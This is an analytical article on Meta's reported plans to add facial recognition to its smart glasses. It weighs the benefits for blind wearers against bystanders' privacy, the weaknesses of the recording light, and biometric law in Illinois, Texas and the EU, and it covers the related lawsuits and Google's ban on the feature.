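One participant in the 2018 study feared that scanning a room with his phone would make him "look like a creep". By 2026, people wearing ordinary-looking glasses ran some of the same risk. SmarterArticles' *Pervert Glasses, Real Harm* (2026) describes the experience of Aled Brassington, an optometrist near Manchester. Most of his customers for Ray-Ban Meta glasses have a visual impairment or a learning difficulty. He wrote to The Guardian in August that press coverage of "pervert glasses" had given his patients a new worry about what strangers would think of them. Adding facial recognition for everyone could increase that worry, and disabled wearers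 would suffer from a reputation that other customers had created.

### Whether accessibility is opening the way to a mass-market feature

Ariana Aboulafia leads disability rights work at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group. In *For Meta’s Smart Glasses, Access Is An Afterthought* (2026), she argues that Meta wanted to use disability rights as "a Trojan horse" for a tool that threatens everyone's privacy. She adds that disabled people are bystanders too. Blind passers-by cannot see the light that warns of recording, and disabled people face a higher risk of stalking and violence from partners.

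Some of Aboulafia's evidence is weaker than it looks. She writes that the American Foundation for the Blind called the glasses "an accessibility tool only by coincidence", and takes this as a sign that disabled people had seen through Meta's motives. The phrase comes from Kelley's review, which is not about facial recognition. He meant that Meta had designed the glasses for social media users and that blind people happened to benefit, and he recommended them for reading and describing objects. Aboulafia also discusses only the two broader versions that Meta was weighing in February, although Bosworth had described a narrower one five weeks before her article appeared.

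The reported plan to release NameTag first at a conference for the blind is better evidence for her argument, though Meta did not carry it out in 2025. Every later account of the plan relies on a single New York Times report on the internal document. It should be treated as a plan that someone at Reality Labs wrote down, not as a company decision.

Meta would have had sensible reasons to choose such a conference. It is a large, noisy event full of people who know each other, the kind of setting where participants in the 2018 study said recognition would be most useful. Some of them also felt more at ease using it among other blind people, who understood what they were doing. But many of the people the glasses scanned there would also have been blind, and so unable to read a notice or see a light. And since Meta planned to offer the feature to the general public next, public relations very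 likely played a part in the choice.

Meta's record does not suggest that blind people's wishes usually determine its decisions. In about 2018, Facebook was promoting facial recognition to a National Federation of the Blind audience as a way to learn who is in a photo, according to the Federation's *Networking that Empowers Innovation*. Facebook withdrew the feature in 2021. In its July resolution, the Federation complains that in November 2024 Meta also closed a simple mobile version of the Facebook website that many blind people relied on, although it acknowledges that Meta usually responds well when people report faults.

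Meta's funding of disability groups complicates this case. In July 2026, Meta announced $2 million in grants to 30 organisations testing uses of its glasses, Mother Jones reported, or about $67,000 each on average. The American Council of the Blind openly states in *Meta AI Glasses and ACB* that it runs demonstrations and support sessions with a Meta grant. Mark Friedman, founder of My Tech for All, told Mother Jones that many disability groups are short of money but that he didn't think Meta was buying them. Rebecca Monteleone, who teaches disability studies at the University of Toledo, worried that such partnerships could make the glasses harder for politicians to regulate.

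A mixed motive does not make the benefit less real, and selling to everyone has advantages for disabled people. Kelley credits the mass market for the low price of the Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which started at $299 when he reviewed them. The blind reviewer in AppleVis' *Meta Ray-Ban Display and Neural Band* notes that even the $799 model costs a fraction of the price of specialist glasses and looks like ordinary Ray-Bans. Ten of the 24 people Gamage and colleagues interviewed wanted devices to be subtle and attractive, and one dreaded having to wear "Big Ski Goggles".

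These are excellent reasons to sell the same glasses to everyone, but they don't justify giving everyone facial recognition. Meta could switch the feature on only for blind wearers, and their glasses would still cost and look the same. The company might reply that it needs a large market to pay for the software, but the June code suggests that Meta had already built much of it.

### A release limited to disabled people

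A limited release would keep most of the benefit while removing most of the scanning. The United States has more than 130,000 blind veterans, according to a figure quoted in Meta's announcement of free glasses for them. If each of them wore a pair with facial recognition, those pairs would equal less than 2 per cent of the more than 7 million sold in 2025. Strangers would meet someone using the feature far less often than if it were open to all.

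Someone would have to check who qualifies, and a system for this already exists for blindness. The American Council of the Blind helps distribute Meta's glasses to veterans who are legally blind, which in the United States means sight of 20/200 or worse in the better eye with correction, or a field of view of 20 degrees or less. An eye clinic can measure both. Organisations that distribute the glasses could also confirm eligibility for facial recognition, although those with Meta grants would have some interest in the programme growing.

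A clinic or charity could give eligible wearers a code that unlocks the feature, so that Meta learns only that they qualify and does not need to see their medical records. This would be wise because a California jury found in 2025 that Meta had improperly collected reproductive health data from users of a period-tracking app, according to Mother Jones.

Any such rule would exclude some people who need the feature. Someone whose sight is slightly too good to count as legally blind may be unable to recognise a friend across a table. Many people with face blindness have never had a diagnosis, and memory loss after a brain injury has no single cut-off like 20/200. Meta could accept a letter from a doctor, but looser evidence requirements would make it easier for people without the need to get access. It could also start with blind people and add other groups once trials showed a benefit, but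 people with equally serious difficulties would have to wait.

Some wearers would resent having to prove a disability to get help with something sighted people do without thinking. Others would lend their glasses or share an account, so the app would need to check who is wearing them. Disabled parking permits raise similar problems, including misuse, but most countries keep them.

Keeping the limit in place is the harder problem. Meta could open the feature to everyone with one update, and the 2025 document describes such a sequence. A promise from Meta would do little to protect bystanders unless a regulator or a court could enforce it.

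## Consent and law for the people being scanned

Even if Meta carefully limited who may use the feature, the decision to scan would rest with the wearer rather than the people in front of the camera. People the wearer enrols may never learn that a phone holds their faceprint, and passers-by cannot refuse a scan they don't know about. This objection is to the faceprint rather than the picture, so it is narrower than a dislike of cameras in public.

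### Three people the camera sees

Bosworth's limit would let the glasses recognise only people the wearer has met in person with the glasses on, and it would protect some people more than others.

Suppose David has just joined the wearer's company and introduces himself. He meets Bosworth's condition, so the limit doesn't stop the wearer from enrolling him. It only prevents colleagues who have never met him from learning his name through their own glasses. The harm is usually small, since the wearer now knows his name anyway, and it is easy to avoid, since the wearer can ask him first. But David may find it hard to say no on his first day if the wearer is his manager, or is blind and clearly needs the help. He might also agree to let the glasses store his name but not notes on every conversation.

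The limit helps former partners least. Suppose a woman lived for two years with a man who wore the glasses, then left him and moved to another city without telling him where. He met her many times while wearing them, and Bosworth's description does not include removing people from the gallery when a relationship ends. If they had separated before he bought the glasses, the limit would keep her out of the gallery, but only until he met her again while wearing them.

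A wearer would recognise a woman he knows without the glasses' help if he were looking at her, but the wide lens could pick her out at the edge of a crowd while he is looking elsewhere. A friend who has never met her could also borrow his glasses and phone to look for her, unless the app checks who is wearing them.

If faceprints are stored only on the wearer's phone, a woman he has scanned would find it harder to get hers deleted. She couldn't ask Meta to delete a faceprint it never had, so she would have to ask the wearer, even if he is someone she is avoiding.

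A stranger on a train benefits most, because the glasses could not name her, whereas the version for public accounts that Meta was weighing in February might have. They would still scan her face, and how much privacy she loses depends on whether the phone deletes the result at once or keeps it in a folder like the one in the June code. Either way, she cannot refuse the scan except by covering her face or moving to another carriage.

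An opt-out list would be awkward to build because the glasses could apply it only by comparing every face with the faceprints of people who had opted out. Meta would have to collect those faceprints and either send them to every wearer's phone or check faces on its servers. The result would be close to the central face database that Meta says it is not building.

### What the recording light tells a bystander

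People can't agree to or object to something they don't notice, so the white light on the frame matters a great deal. Meta (2026) says it blinks when the glasses capture something "for your gallery", meaning the wearer's photos and videos, not a set of faceprints. Biometric Update points out that this wording is narrower than Meta's other privacy claims, since it covers only pictures the wearer keeps.

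The Hamburg data protection authority tested the glasses and found that the light on the second generation stays off when the wearer asks the assistant about the surroundings, while on the first generation it glows dimly. PPC Land (2026) summarises the authority's 53-page report of 10 September 2026. The authority, which is not suing Meta, supports the Dutch consumer association's similar finding. Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey wrote to Meta asking for any tests of camera use that doesn't switch on the light, according to Fox Rothschild's *Do We Have An Expectation Of Privacy In Public?* (2026).

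Facial recognition is closer to asking the assistant a question than to taking a photo, so if Meta kept its present rule for the indicator light, second-generation glasses could look for matches with the light off. Meta has not said how the light would work during facial recognition. Even if it came on, a bystander could not tell whether the wearer was taking a picture or checking a face.

The Hamburg investigators found the light essentially invisible outdoors or in direct sunlight, and useful only to people who stand close and look straight at the frame. Meta has rejected a sound loud enough for everyone nearby to hear because it considers this impractical.

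Meta has worked harder to prevent tampering with the light. The glasses already disabled the camera if the wearer covered the light. On 7 July 2026, the day before Bosworth's interview, Meta announced that second-generation glasses would also disable the camera if they detected that someone had damaged or destroyed the light, PPC Land reported. *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses*, by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), adds that Meta was removing Facebook Marketplace listings from people who offered to disable the light and threatening them with bans or legal action.

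The Hamburg investigators found two other ways around the safeguard. Some stickers and paints blocked the light but let enough daylight reach the sensor to fool it. The glasses also checked for a cover only when a video began, so a wearer could start filming and then cover the light. According to Outlook Business, a further update closes the second gap by stopping the recording when the light is covered. These updates make covert filming harder, but they don't protect people whose faces the glasses check while the light is off by design.

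The "super sensing" project would make the problem much larger. In July the Financial Times reported that Meta was testing a prototype that records sound continuously and takes a photo every few seconds, so the wearer can later ask about what they saw or heard. Executives had discussed leaving the light off in this mode, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Neither Meta nor the wearer would have access to the raw recordings, and the plans could change. Meta declined to comment on internal prototypes but said its glasses "need to be loved" by wearers and the people around them.

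Glasses that took a photo every five seconds would take 5,760 in an eight-hour day. If a light blinked for each one, people would probably stop paying attention to it, and without a light they would have no warning. Any small signal on the frame therefore seems unlikely to give useful notice of a camera that runs all day.

### Illinois and the faceprint on someone else's phone

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is one of the strictest biometric laws in the United States. Before a company collects someone's faceprint, it must tell them in writing that it is doing so, for what purpose and for how long, and get a written release from them. A company that possesses faceprints must publish a schedule for destroying them once they have served their purpose, or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. If these duties applied to Meta,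 a friendly nod from the person being scanned would not meet the requirement for a written release.

People can sue under Illinois's biometric privacy law (BIPA) for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. A 2024 amendment limits each person to one recovery instead of one per scan. A federal appeals court applied the limit to older pending cases in April 2026, as Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) explains. Someone the glasses scanned 50 times could therefore recover $1,000 at the lower rate, not $50,000. Damages could still total $1 billion at that rate if 10,000 wearers in Illinois each enrolled 100 different people without a release.

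Whether Meta would owe any of these duties depends on whether it "collects" or "possesses" a faceprint that never leaves the wearer's phone. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court held that Apple did not possess or collect the data used in the fingerprint and face checks that unlock its devices, because users captured their own data with Apple's tools, could switch the features off and delete the results, and did not allege that Apple kept anything on its servers. A federal judge had ruled the other way in 2021 in *Hazlitt v. Apple*, a case about Apple's photo app, whose users said they could neither delete the faceprints nor turn the feature off.

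On 7 August 2026, a month after Bosworth's interview, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, sided with the *Barnett* approach in *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America*. The case concerned an app that makes a faceprint of each face in a user's saved photos and groups the pictures by person. The users said they could not disable it. The court held that the act applies only if a company has some control over the data itself, and that supplying the software is not enough.

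The judges compared Samsung to the maker of a camera lucida, a prism that helps an artist trace a sitter's face onto paper. The maker does not control the portraits. Similarly, the users had not alleged that their faceprints left their devices, or that Samsung could access, change or use them. The court also refused to assume that faceprints were sent to Samsung's servers with backed-up photos.

The ruling strongly favors a design like the one Bosworth described. The court included "other passersby" in photos among the people whose faceprints would fall outside the act if the faceprints stayed on the user's device. If the ruling stands, the Illinois law may be much less of an obstacle than Bosworth believed in 2023.

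However, NameTag differs from Samsung's app in ways that could matter. If David could show that Meta was able to add or change faceprints through the live updates in the June code, he would have the kind of evidence that Samsung's customers lacked. Lawyers writing for the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) warn that companies that receive the data on their servers or keep access to it will probably need another defence.

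The court also stressed that Samsung's customers took their pictures voluntarily. A wearer who says "remember this person" does much the same, but glasses that look for faces all day take most of their pictures without the wearer choosing to. The named plaintiffs also owned the phones, whereas David doesn't own the glasses and never accepted any terms, though it is not obvious that this would change who controls the data.

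If Meta does not collect David's faceprint, the wearer may be the one who does. The act's definition of a private entity includes individuals, and the wearer would be capturing someone else's face, unlike the people in *Barnett*, who captured their own. However, none of these rulings made a user liable, and suing a blind man for storing a friend's face would be an unappealing way to enforce the law.

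A stranger whose faceprint matches nobody has a different case. The closest ruling is the Ninth Circuit's *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024). Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but friends uploaded photos of him and the tagging software processed his face. The trial judge thought it unreasonable to require consent from total strangers. The appeals court rejected that reasoning because Illinois's biometric privacy act protects "a person's or a customer's" data, which includes people who have no relationship with the company.

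Zellmer still lost because the court found, on the evidence before it, that the string of numbers Facebook had made from his face could not identify him and so was not a biometric identifier under the act. Facebook had compared the numbers with the faceprints of his friends' connections who had switched recognition on, then immediately deleted them. The court did not decide whether making and immediately deleting the numbers would otherwise count as collecting.

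The stranger would be in nearly the same position if the phone deleted her faceprint immediately. If the app instead kept the faceprint and matched it after the wearer learned her name, it could plainly be used to identify her, and *Zellmer* would help Meta much less. Meta would then have to rely on the Samsung ruling and on the data staying on the phone. Quick deletion would therefore strengthen Meta's legal position as well as protect her privacy.

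Neither federal ruling settles what the Illinois statute means. Goldman (2024), in *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit*, noted that courts don't usually treat the California-based Ninth Circuit as the leading expert on Illinois law, and that other courts might not follow it. The Samsung decision binds only federal courts in its own circuit, and the judges assumed without deciding that the act covered the faceprints. Bott (2026), in *7th Circ. May Seek Ill. Justices' Input In Hyundai BIPA Row*, reported that one judge in a similar case about cameras in Hyundai cars suggested the Illinois Supreme Court may need to answer the question.

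### Texas and the rest of the United States

Texas also requires notice and consent before anyone captures a person's face geometry for a commercial purpose, but the consent need not be in writing. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation. A wearer who wants to remember someone's name has no commercial purpose, so the state would probably have to argue that Meta captures the face through the glasses. Texas courts don't have to follow the Seventh Circuit's reasoning, which was about another state's law.

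Texas is already investigating the glasses. In May 2026 Attorney General Ken Paxton, whose office had brought the photo-tagging case, demanded information from Meta about recording and biometric data but did not sue. According to Biometric Update's *Texas AG opens investigation into Meta glasses over privacy, biometric concerns*, his office says the glasses have an "always enabled" mode in which they process video without the light on.

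Biometric Update notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal law comparable to the Illinois act. In a state without its own biometric law, the former partner might be able to use laws against stalking or harassment if she found out what was happening, but the stranger would have very little legal recourse. The rules for scanning people with the glasses could therefore differ considerably between neighboring states.

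### The European Union

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats faceprints used to identify people as especially sensitive and forbids processing them unless a narrow exception applies. The most relevant exception is the explicit consent of the person being scanned. The Hamburg report concludes that if Meta switched facial recognition on, both Meta and the wearer would have to meet these requirements. The investigators found empty tables for storing and grouping faces in the companion app but could not confirm that any recognition was running.

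The authority was more sympathetic to blind wearers. It accepted that they may have a legitimate interest in using the glasses to find their way and take part in social life, and that this interest could sometimes outweigh a bystander's. A white cane or guide dog also makes them easier to notice. But this reasoning applies to ordinary personal data under the GDPR. Article 9 has no general exception for legitimate interests, so blindness alone probably would not allow a wearer to store David's faceprint without his explicit consent.

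The main way for wearers to avoid the GDPR is the household exemption, under which the regulation does not apply to purely personal activities. The EU's highest court interpreted this exemption narrowly in *Ryneš* (2014). After attacks on his home, František Ryneš installed a fixed camera that filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the house opposite. The court held that this was not purely personal because the camera covered a public space and pointed outwards from his private property.

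The Hamburg authority applies similar reasoning to glasses, comparing a commuter who wears them on public transport with someone operating a body camera. It believes the GDPR will "generally" not allow wearers to record people beyond close family and friends, according to MLex's *Meta AI Glasses use will usually breach EU privacy rules* (2026).

Noerr's *Private video recordings made using wearables in public spaces* disagrees, arguing that *Ryneš* was about continuous surveillance of one fixed area and that the exemption depends on a recording's purpose, not its location. A tourist who films a holiday memory in a public square still has a private purpose.

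This argument is good for the occasional holiday video but weaker for glasses that check every face on a train, because that scanning is continuous and indiscriminate even though the camera moves. The comparison with the tourist is more convincing if the wearer only occasionally asks for a name. Meta's choice of how to trigger recognition could therefore affect the wearer's legal position as well as the number of people scanned.

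On 13 October 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, adopted its Statement 1/2026 on smart glasses. According to the press release on Europrivacy (2026), sharing a photo with family or friends or translating a private conversation would normally fall within the household exemption from EU data protection law. Posting the photo on a public account, or using the glasses for professional or political activities, would not. Data protection rules could therefore apply to a journalist or manager who uses the glasses at work.

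The European Data Protection Board wants warnings that are reliable and hard to ignore, such as bright lights, sounds or notifications on nearby phones. A&O Shearman's *European Data Protection Board (EDPB) Releases Smart Glasses Statement* (2026) adds that bystanders' consent is not valid if the company gets it only after recording them. This would be a problem for glasses that look for faces continuously, because they would make a bystander's faceprint before anyone asked for consent. A wearer who asked before taking a picture would avoid the problem for that bystander, but not for people in the background.

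The regulators had already considered a similar case in their 2020 guidelines on video cameras, in which a hotel wanted to use facial recognition to spot VIP guests who had agreed to it. The Board said the hotel would also need consent from every other guest it scanned while looking for them. On that view, David's agreement does not count as consent from the stranger on the train, however quickly the phone deletes her faceprint.

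The statement also makes clear that companies can't pass their duties on to users. If Meta decides the purposes and means of the processing, it could remain bound by the GDPR even where the wearer is exempt. For Illinois law, the Seventh Circuit applied a different test, asking who controls the data. Under the European test, a company might be responsible without ever seeing a faceprint. Meta could answer that it only supplies software and that the wearer decides whom to remember, but no ruling on NameTag has tested that defence.

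UA.News' *EU regulators call for recording signals on smart glasses* notes that the statement is not legally binding, but regulators will use it to judge whether wearers and companies comply. The table separates the firmer legal points from those a court or regulator would still have to decide.

| | Settled | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | A company that collects faceprints needs a written release | Whether the state's highest court agrees that faceprints on a user's device fall outside the act |
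| Texas | Commercial capture of face geometry needs notice and consent | Whether Meta captures a faceprint that stays on the wearer's phone |
| European Union | Article 9 covers faceprints used to identify people; public posting ends the household exemption | Whether private recognition in public places is exempt; whether Meta is responsible for matching done only on the phone |

### Whether to ban the feature or punish its misuse

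The civil liberties groups that wrote to Meta in April want it to abandon facial recognition on its glasses altogether. They are most concerned about people who depend on strangers not knowing who they are. Biometric Update's account of the Texas investigation lists abuse victims, immigrants, LGBTQ+ people, protesters and workers among those the groups consider at risk, and a later fine would not restore the safety of a woman identified outside a refuge.

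They oppose every version, even a limited one, because the wearer can't consent for other people and a small light can't inform them. They also argue that an update could remove any limit set in software. In their view, better safeguards would mostly make the feature easier to sell, and once millions of people wore glasses that could recognise faces, Meta could widen the gallery much more easily than regulators could narrow it again.

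The groups wrote before Bosworth described his narrower version, but the example of the former partner shows that much of their argument still applies. She is the kind of person they want to protect, and the limit does little for her. Their position is less persuasive for a man with dementia who uses the glasses at home to recognise ten relatives, all of whom have agreed. A complete ban would prevent this use too. The groups could answer that Meta can't reliably restrict the glasses to home use. That is true of an ordinary consumer product, but less so of one that a clinic sets up and supervises.

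The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, takes nearly the opposite view. In *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses*, Ambrose (2026) argues that new rules aimed at this technology are premature. Cameras and camera phones caused similar alarm at first, and anyone who wants to film strangers all day can already use a phone, which has no warning light. The glasses also translate conversations and help blind people identify objects and avoid hazards.

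ITIF's Ambrose acknowledges that some men have used the glasses to film women and girls, and that people sell accessories that block the light without triggering Meta's safeguard. Ambrose proposes acting against those accessories, much as US law bans GPS jammers and many states ban covers that hide number plates from toll cameras. All 50 states have laws on recording conversations, hospitals must follow health privacy rules, and New York's courts already forbid visitors to wear smart glasses. For wider privacy concerns, ITIF wants one comprehensive federal law that applies to every technology.

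Much of this is sensible for cameras. A ban on light-blocking accessories would be easy to justify and would take nothing from honest wearers. Ambrose also saw the prospect of new European rules as a bad sign, but the Board's statement, adopted the day the article appeared, mainly explains how existing law applies, which is closer to ITIF's own approach than Ambrose expected.

The argument works less well for facial recognition, because most of the laws Ambrose lists govern recording. A phone can compute a faceprint from a single image and then delete the image, without recording any conversation. Laws against misuse also usually depend on the victim noticing. The woman on the train will never know that the glasses checked her face, and the former partner may find out only when the wearer is standing in front of her. The comparison with phones is also not very close, since a raised phone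 is easier to notice than glasses.

A comprehensive federal law could fill much of this gap, and ITIF is right that it would be simpler than a different rule in each state. But if Congress copied the Illinois act and courts read it as the Seventh Circuit did, a gallery that stayed on the wearer's phone could fall outside the new law too. Congress would have to specify whether a company is responsible for faceprints that its software makes on a customer's device.

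## August to December 2026: a patent application, lawsuits and Google's opposite choice

In the five months after Bosworth's interview, Meta neither released facial recognition for its glasses nor gave up the idea. Most of the new claims about its plans came from a patent application and a lawsuit, both weaker evidence than the code WIRED found in June.

### The dinner-party patent application

On 13 August 2026, the US patent office published a Meta application called "Smart Cameras Enabled by Assistant Systems". It describes an AI assistant that chooses what a camera should film and could use facial recognition, among other methods, to do so.

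The example that drew attention is a dinner party. In Biometric Update's account, several people surround someone wearing augmented reality glasses. The assistant recognises one of them as the wearer's wife and rates her higher for "interestingness", so the camera centres on her and blurs the others or leaves them out of the frame. It could also use facial expressions to choose whom to film, such as two people who are laughing. Cox (2026), in *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People*, adds that the system would save a clip whenever someone it recognises does something, such as picking up an object or walking around, and then turn the clips into a highlight reel of the evening.

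Bosworth had described a feature that tells the wearer who someone is. The system in the patent application instead identifies people, such as the wearer's wife at dinner, to decide what to record. The wearer could therefore end up with video of his guests as well as their faceprints.

The application also covers privacy settings that could let users restrict facial and expression recognition, stop others from searching for their identity, and limit biometric data to particular purposes. Some of the processing could run on the device. Biometric Update asks whether the settings that count would be the wearer's or those of the person in front of the camera. A guest with a Meta account could perhaps set a preference, but the glasses would have to identify the guest before they could apply it. A guest without an account would have nowhere to set one.

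Cox wrote that the document gives "new, granular insight into what Meta may be planning". That is probably too strong, because the text is old. The application is a continuation of one from 2022, which continues one Meta filed in 2019. Under US patent rules, a continuation reuses the earlier description and can't add new technical content. The applicant changes only the claims, the numbered statements that define what nobody else may make or sell. The dinner party example therefore very likely dates from 2019, when Facebook was still suggesting photo tags and had not yet sold any camera glasses.

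The patent office also publishes most applications whether or not it later grants them, and large companies patent many things they never make. At most, the new application, a continuation, shows that Meta still thought the idea worth protecting some time after the 2022 application and after shutting down facial recognition on Facebook.

### The lawsuit over Facebook and Instagram photos

Two families sued Meta in a federal court in Illinois on 4 September, according to their lawyers, Wexler Boley & Elgersma (2026). Kimery (2026) reported the case on 7 September in *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses*, and WIRED reported it a week later. Sumsub's *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged Biometric Data Collection* (2026) names the plaintiffs as Francisco Alvarez of Illinois, Jeremy Wahl of California, and a child of each.

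They allege that Meta used people's Facebook and Instagram photos to train and test NameTag, and that it also extracted faceprints from those photos, stored them on its servers, and would use them to identify people in front of the glasses. Training on the photos would not by itself let the glasses name anyone in them, but a gallery of faceprints made from the photos would, even if the wearer had never met the person.

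The complaint is not entirely consistent about whether such a gallery already exists. In a passage that PetaPixel quotes, the families write that Meta "had a collection" of faceprints on its servers that it was ready to use. In another, quoted in NDTV's *Meta Sued For Using Facebook, Instagram Photos To Train AI*, they write that NameTag "would work by" making faceprints from users' photos and storing them on Meta's servers.

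The allegation about the gallery rests on two things, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Smart Glasses Facial Recognition* (2026). One is reports that Meta employees said NameTag could recognise the wearer's connections or people with public Instagram accounts. The other is a Meta patent on matching faces against profile photos and other images the company holds. (The August application, as Cox and Biometric Update describe it, is about what a camera films, so this is probably a different document.)

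That is weak support. The reported remarks closely resemble the two options The New York Times described in February, when Meta had not chosen either. A patent describes a method but doesn't show that anyone used it. WIRED could not initially establish where NameTag's faceprints would come from.

The June code gives the families some support, since the app's face database could receive live updates from Meta. Bosworth's description counts against them, because a wearer whose gallery starts empty has no use for faceprints made from Instagram. But the suit also covers what Meta did while developing the feature, and the company could have experimented with photos from its platforms before settling on a narrower design. The allegation is plausible but unproven. If the judge lets the case continue, the families can demand internal documents from Meta, which could reveal more than its executives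 have said in interviews.

The families also accuse Meta of training its image generators, Emu and Muse Image, on biometric information. They want to represent everyone in the United States whose image someone uploaded to Facebook or Instagram since 4 September 2021, or submitted to Meta's image models. They are suing under the Illinois biometric law and California's privacy and publicity laws.

Meta told WIRED that the suit "is without merit and misrepresents our work". It added that if it released such a feature, it would do so "with full transparency".

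In November Meta asked the judge to dismiss the case, as Bott (2026) reported in *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*. Biometric Update's *Meta invokes financial institution exemption to fight biometric AI lawsuit* lists the company's arguments. Meta says the plaintiffs can't show that it used their photos among all the public photos its 3 billion monthly users have posted. It also says that photographs are not biometric identifiers under the Illinois act, and that numbers computed from a face don't count either unless they can be linked to a person's identity.

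Meta's most surprising argument is that it is a financial institution. The Illinois act exempts institutions covered by a federal law on financial privacy, and Meta says it qualifies through its subsidiary Meta Payments. The argument has worked for other companies. If it succeeded here, Meta could probably use it against any later claim over NameTag under the act, wherever the faceprints were stored.

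None of these arguments requires Meta to say whether it ever made faceprints for NameTag from users' photos. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case normally assumes that the alleged facts are true, so arguing this way isn't evasive in itself. The users opposed the motion in early December (Wood, 2026, *Meta Can't Tap BIPA Exclusion In AI Training Fight, Users Say*).

### From a "central" to a "universal" database

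Meta's September statement about the lawsuit ended with "we are not building a universal face database". In June, its spokesperson had said "central" instead of "universal". The difference is especially important in this lawsuit because the families allege that Meta has a gallery of Facebook and Instagram users on its own servers. Such a gallery would be central but not universal, so the September wording, unlike the June wording, does not directly contradict the allegation.

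The change in wording may have an innocent explanation. Meta did not withdraw its June statement, and it may have meant "misrepresents our work" to cover the alleged gallery too. Bosworth had said "global central database" in July, and a press officer could easily have turned "global" into "universal". One changed word is not evidence that Meta had built a central database or decided to build one.

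Still, companies usually take legal advice before commenting on a lawsuit, and the newer denial rules out less than the older one. Both denials are also about what Meta is building now, and neither covers whether it has already made face profiles for the glasses. WIRED asked Meta about that in June and got no answer. Meta could clear this up by repeating the word "central" and answering WIRED's question.

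### The separate suit over footage seen by contractors

Another class action over the glasses made news in September, but it is not about facial recognition. Customers filed it in federal court in California in March. They allege that Meta advertised the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" while contractors watched and labelled recordings to train its AI, as Hong (2026) explains in *‘Feeding the beast’*.

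The allegations draw on an investigation by two Swedish newspapers, which interviewed workers at Sama, an outsourcing company based in Kenya. The workers described footage of people changing clothes, using bathrooms and having sex. The complaint also says some workers could see identifiable faces in recordings that Meta was supposed to have anonymised.

Hong reports that lawyers added bystanders to the suit on 31 August, while Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Hit With Sweeping New Claims*, gives the date as 1 September. The lawyers argue that even someone who notices the glasses and agrees to be recorded has not agreed to let overseas workers inspect the footage. Similar reasoning would apply to David, who might hear the wearer say "remember this person" without learning that the phone is making a faceprint.

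Meta disputes the allegations. It says it may review what people share with its AI to improve its products, and that it filters this data to help remove identifying information. No court has decided whether the claims are true.

Facial recognition that ran entirely on the phone would avoid this problem, because no image would reach a contractor. But wearers may ask for names and other details in the same question. If a blind wearer asked who was in the room and what they were doing, the phone could supply the names, but answering the rest would presumably still require sending a picture to Meta.

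### What Meta announced at Connect

Meta held its Connect conference on 23 September, nine days after WIRED reported the lawsuit. The new products included a $349 pair of smart glasses without cameras and $1,299 virtual reality glasses due in spring 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta’s new wearables bring an AI agent, cameras and fresh privacy concerns*. Meta also plans to add Muse, its AI agent, to the smart glasses so that wearers can ask it to book appointments or find flights.

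The newspaper's report does not mention facial recognition. It discusses privacy and the "pervert glasses" nickname at some length, so it would almost certainly have covered a launch or demonstration of NameTag. Someone at Meta may still have mentioned facial recognition in a smaller session.

Zuckerberg also said that new protections for some of the glasses' AI features would prevent anyone, even Meta, from accessing users' data. If they work, they would be a stronger safeguard than a promise not to look. They could also complicate the argument about where Meta stores faceprints. Meta might one day process faces on its own servers without its staff being able to read the data, and then say that this is as private as keeping the data on the phone. Bystanders would still need to know whose faces the system could recognise.

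Glasses without a camera solve the problem completely for the people around the wearer, but they can't read a menu aloud or identify who has come in. Blind people therefore have more reason than most customers to keep buying the camera-equipped glasses that bystanders distrust.

### The senators' letters

Senators Edward Markey, Ron Wyden and Jeff Merkley had written to Zuckerberg on 17 March to ask about the facial recognition plan that The New York Times had reported. According to the summary in the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Urge transparency from Meta on its plan to integrate technology* (2026), the technology may offer real benefits to blind and visually impaired people, but Meta's record on privacy raises serious questions about the plan.

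Wyden and Markey wrote again in late October, this time about the glasses already on sale. *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks* (Mangalam, 2026) quotes them as calling the glasses "tailor-made for invading the privacy" of users and bystanders. According to Engadget's *Senators are looking into 'serious privacy risks' with Meta's AI glasses* (2026), the senators asked about cameras that switch on by accident, tampering with the recording light, and when employees or contractors can see images. They also asked whether Meta had tested the glasses for safety and examined their effect on human rights before release.

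The question most relevant to faces was whether the glasses blur faces and number plates in certain AI interactions. Blurring needs only face detection, so even a full answer would reveal little about NameTag. It would still matter for Meta's credibility, because the company wants people to trust its account of what its software does with faces.

Mangalam says the deadline for a reply was 25 November, while Engadget says it was 26 November, which was Thanksgiving. Neither Meta nor the senators appear to have published a reply by early December. But Kulche reported that Meta answered much the same question in the Amsterdam court on 26 November, giving the account of face removal that the Dutch consumer association's test contradicts.

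### Google bans what Meta is exploring

Google is returning to the market where Google Glass failed. Its new glasses, developed with Samsung and the eyewear brands Warby Parker and Gentle Monster, are due in shops on 10 December. Prices start at $395, according to Tom's Guide's *I asked Google how they're going to overcome the 'pervert glasses' backlash* (2026).

When the wearer asks Gemini, Google's AI assistant, about something in view, the glasses send the image to the phone, where software covers bystanders' faces before the image reaches Gemini. Juston Payne, who manages the product at Google, told Tom's Guide that the company does not use these images to train Gemini or target adverts, and that human reviewers can't look at them.

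Google's rules for the glasses also prohibit facial recognition and any other real-time identification of bystanders, as Biometric Update's *Google’s AI glasses raise questions about enforcing biometric privacy protections* explains. As written, the rules are close to what the 75 organisations had asked Meta for in April.

| | Google's glasses | Meta's glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition | Prohibited | Under exploration, not released |
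| Faces in questions to the assistant | Google says its software covers them first | Meta says its software removes them first; a Dutch test found that it did not |
| Recording light during such questions | Off | Off on second-generation models |
| Human review of such images | Google says no | Meta says it may review data |

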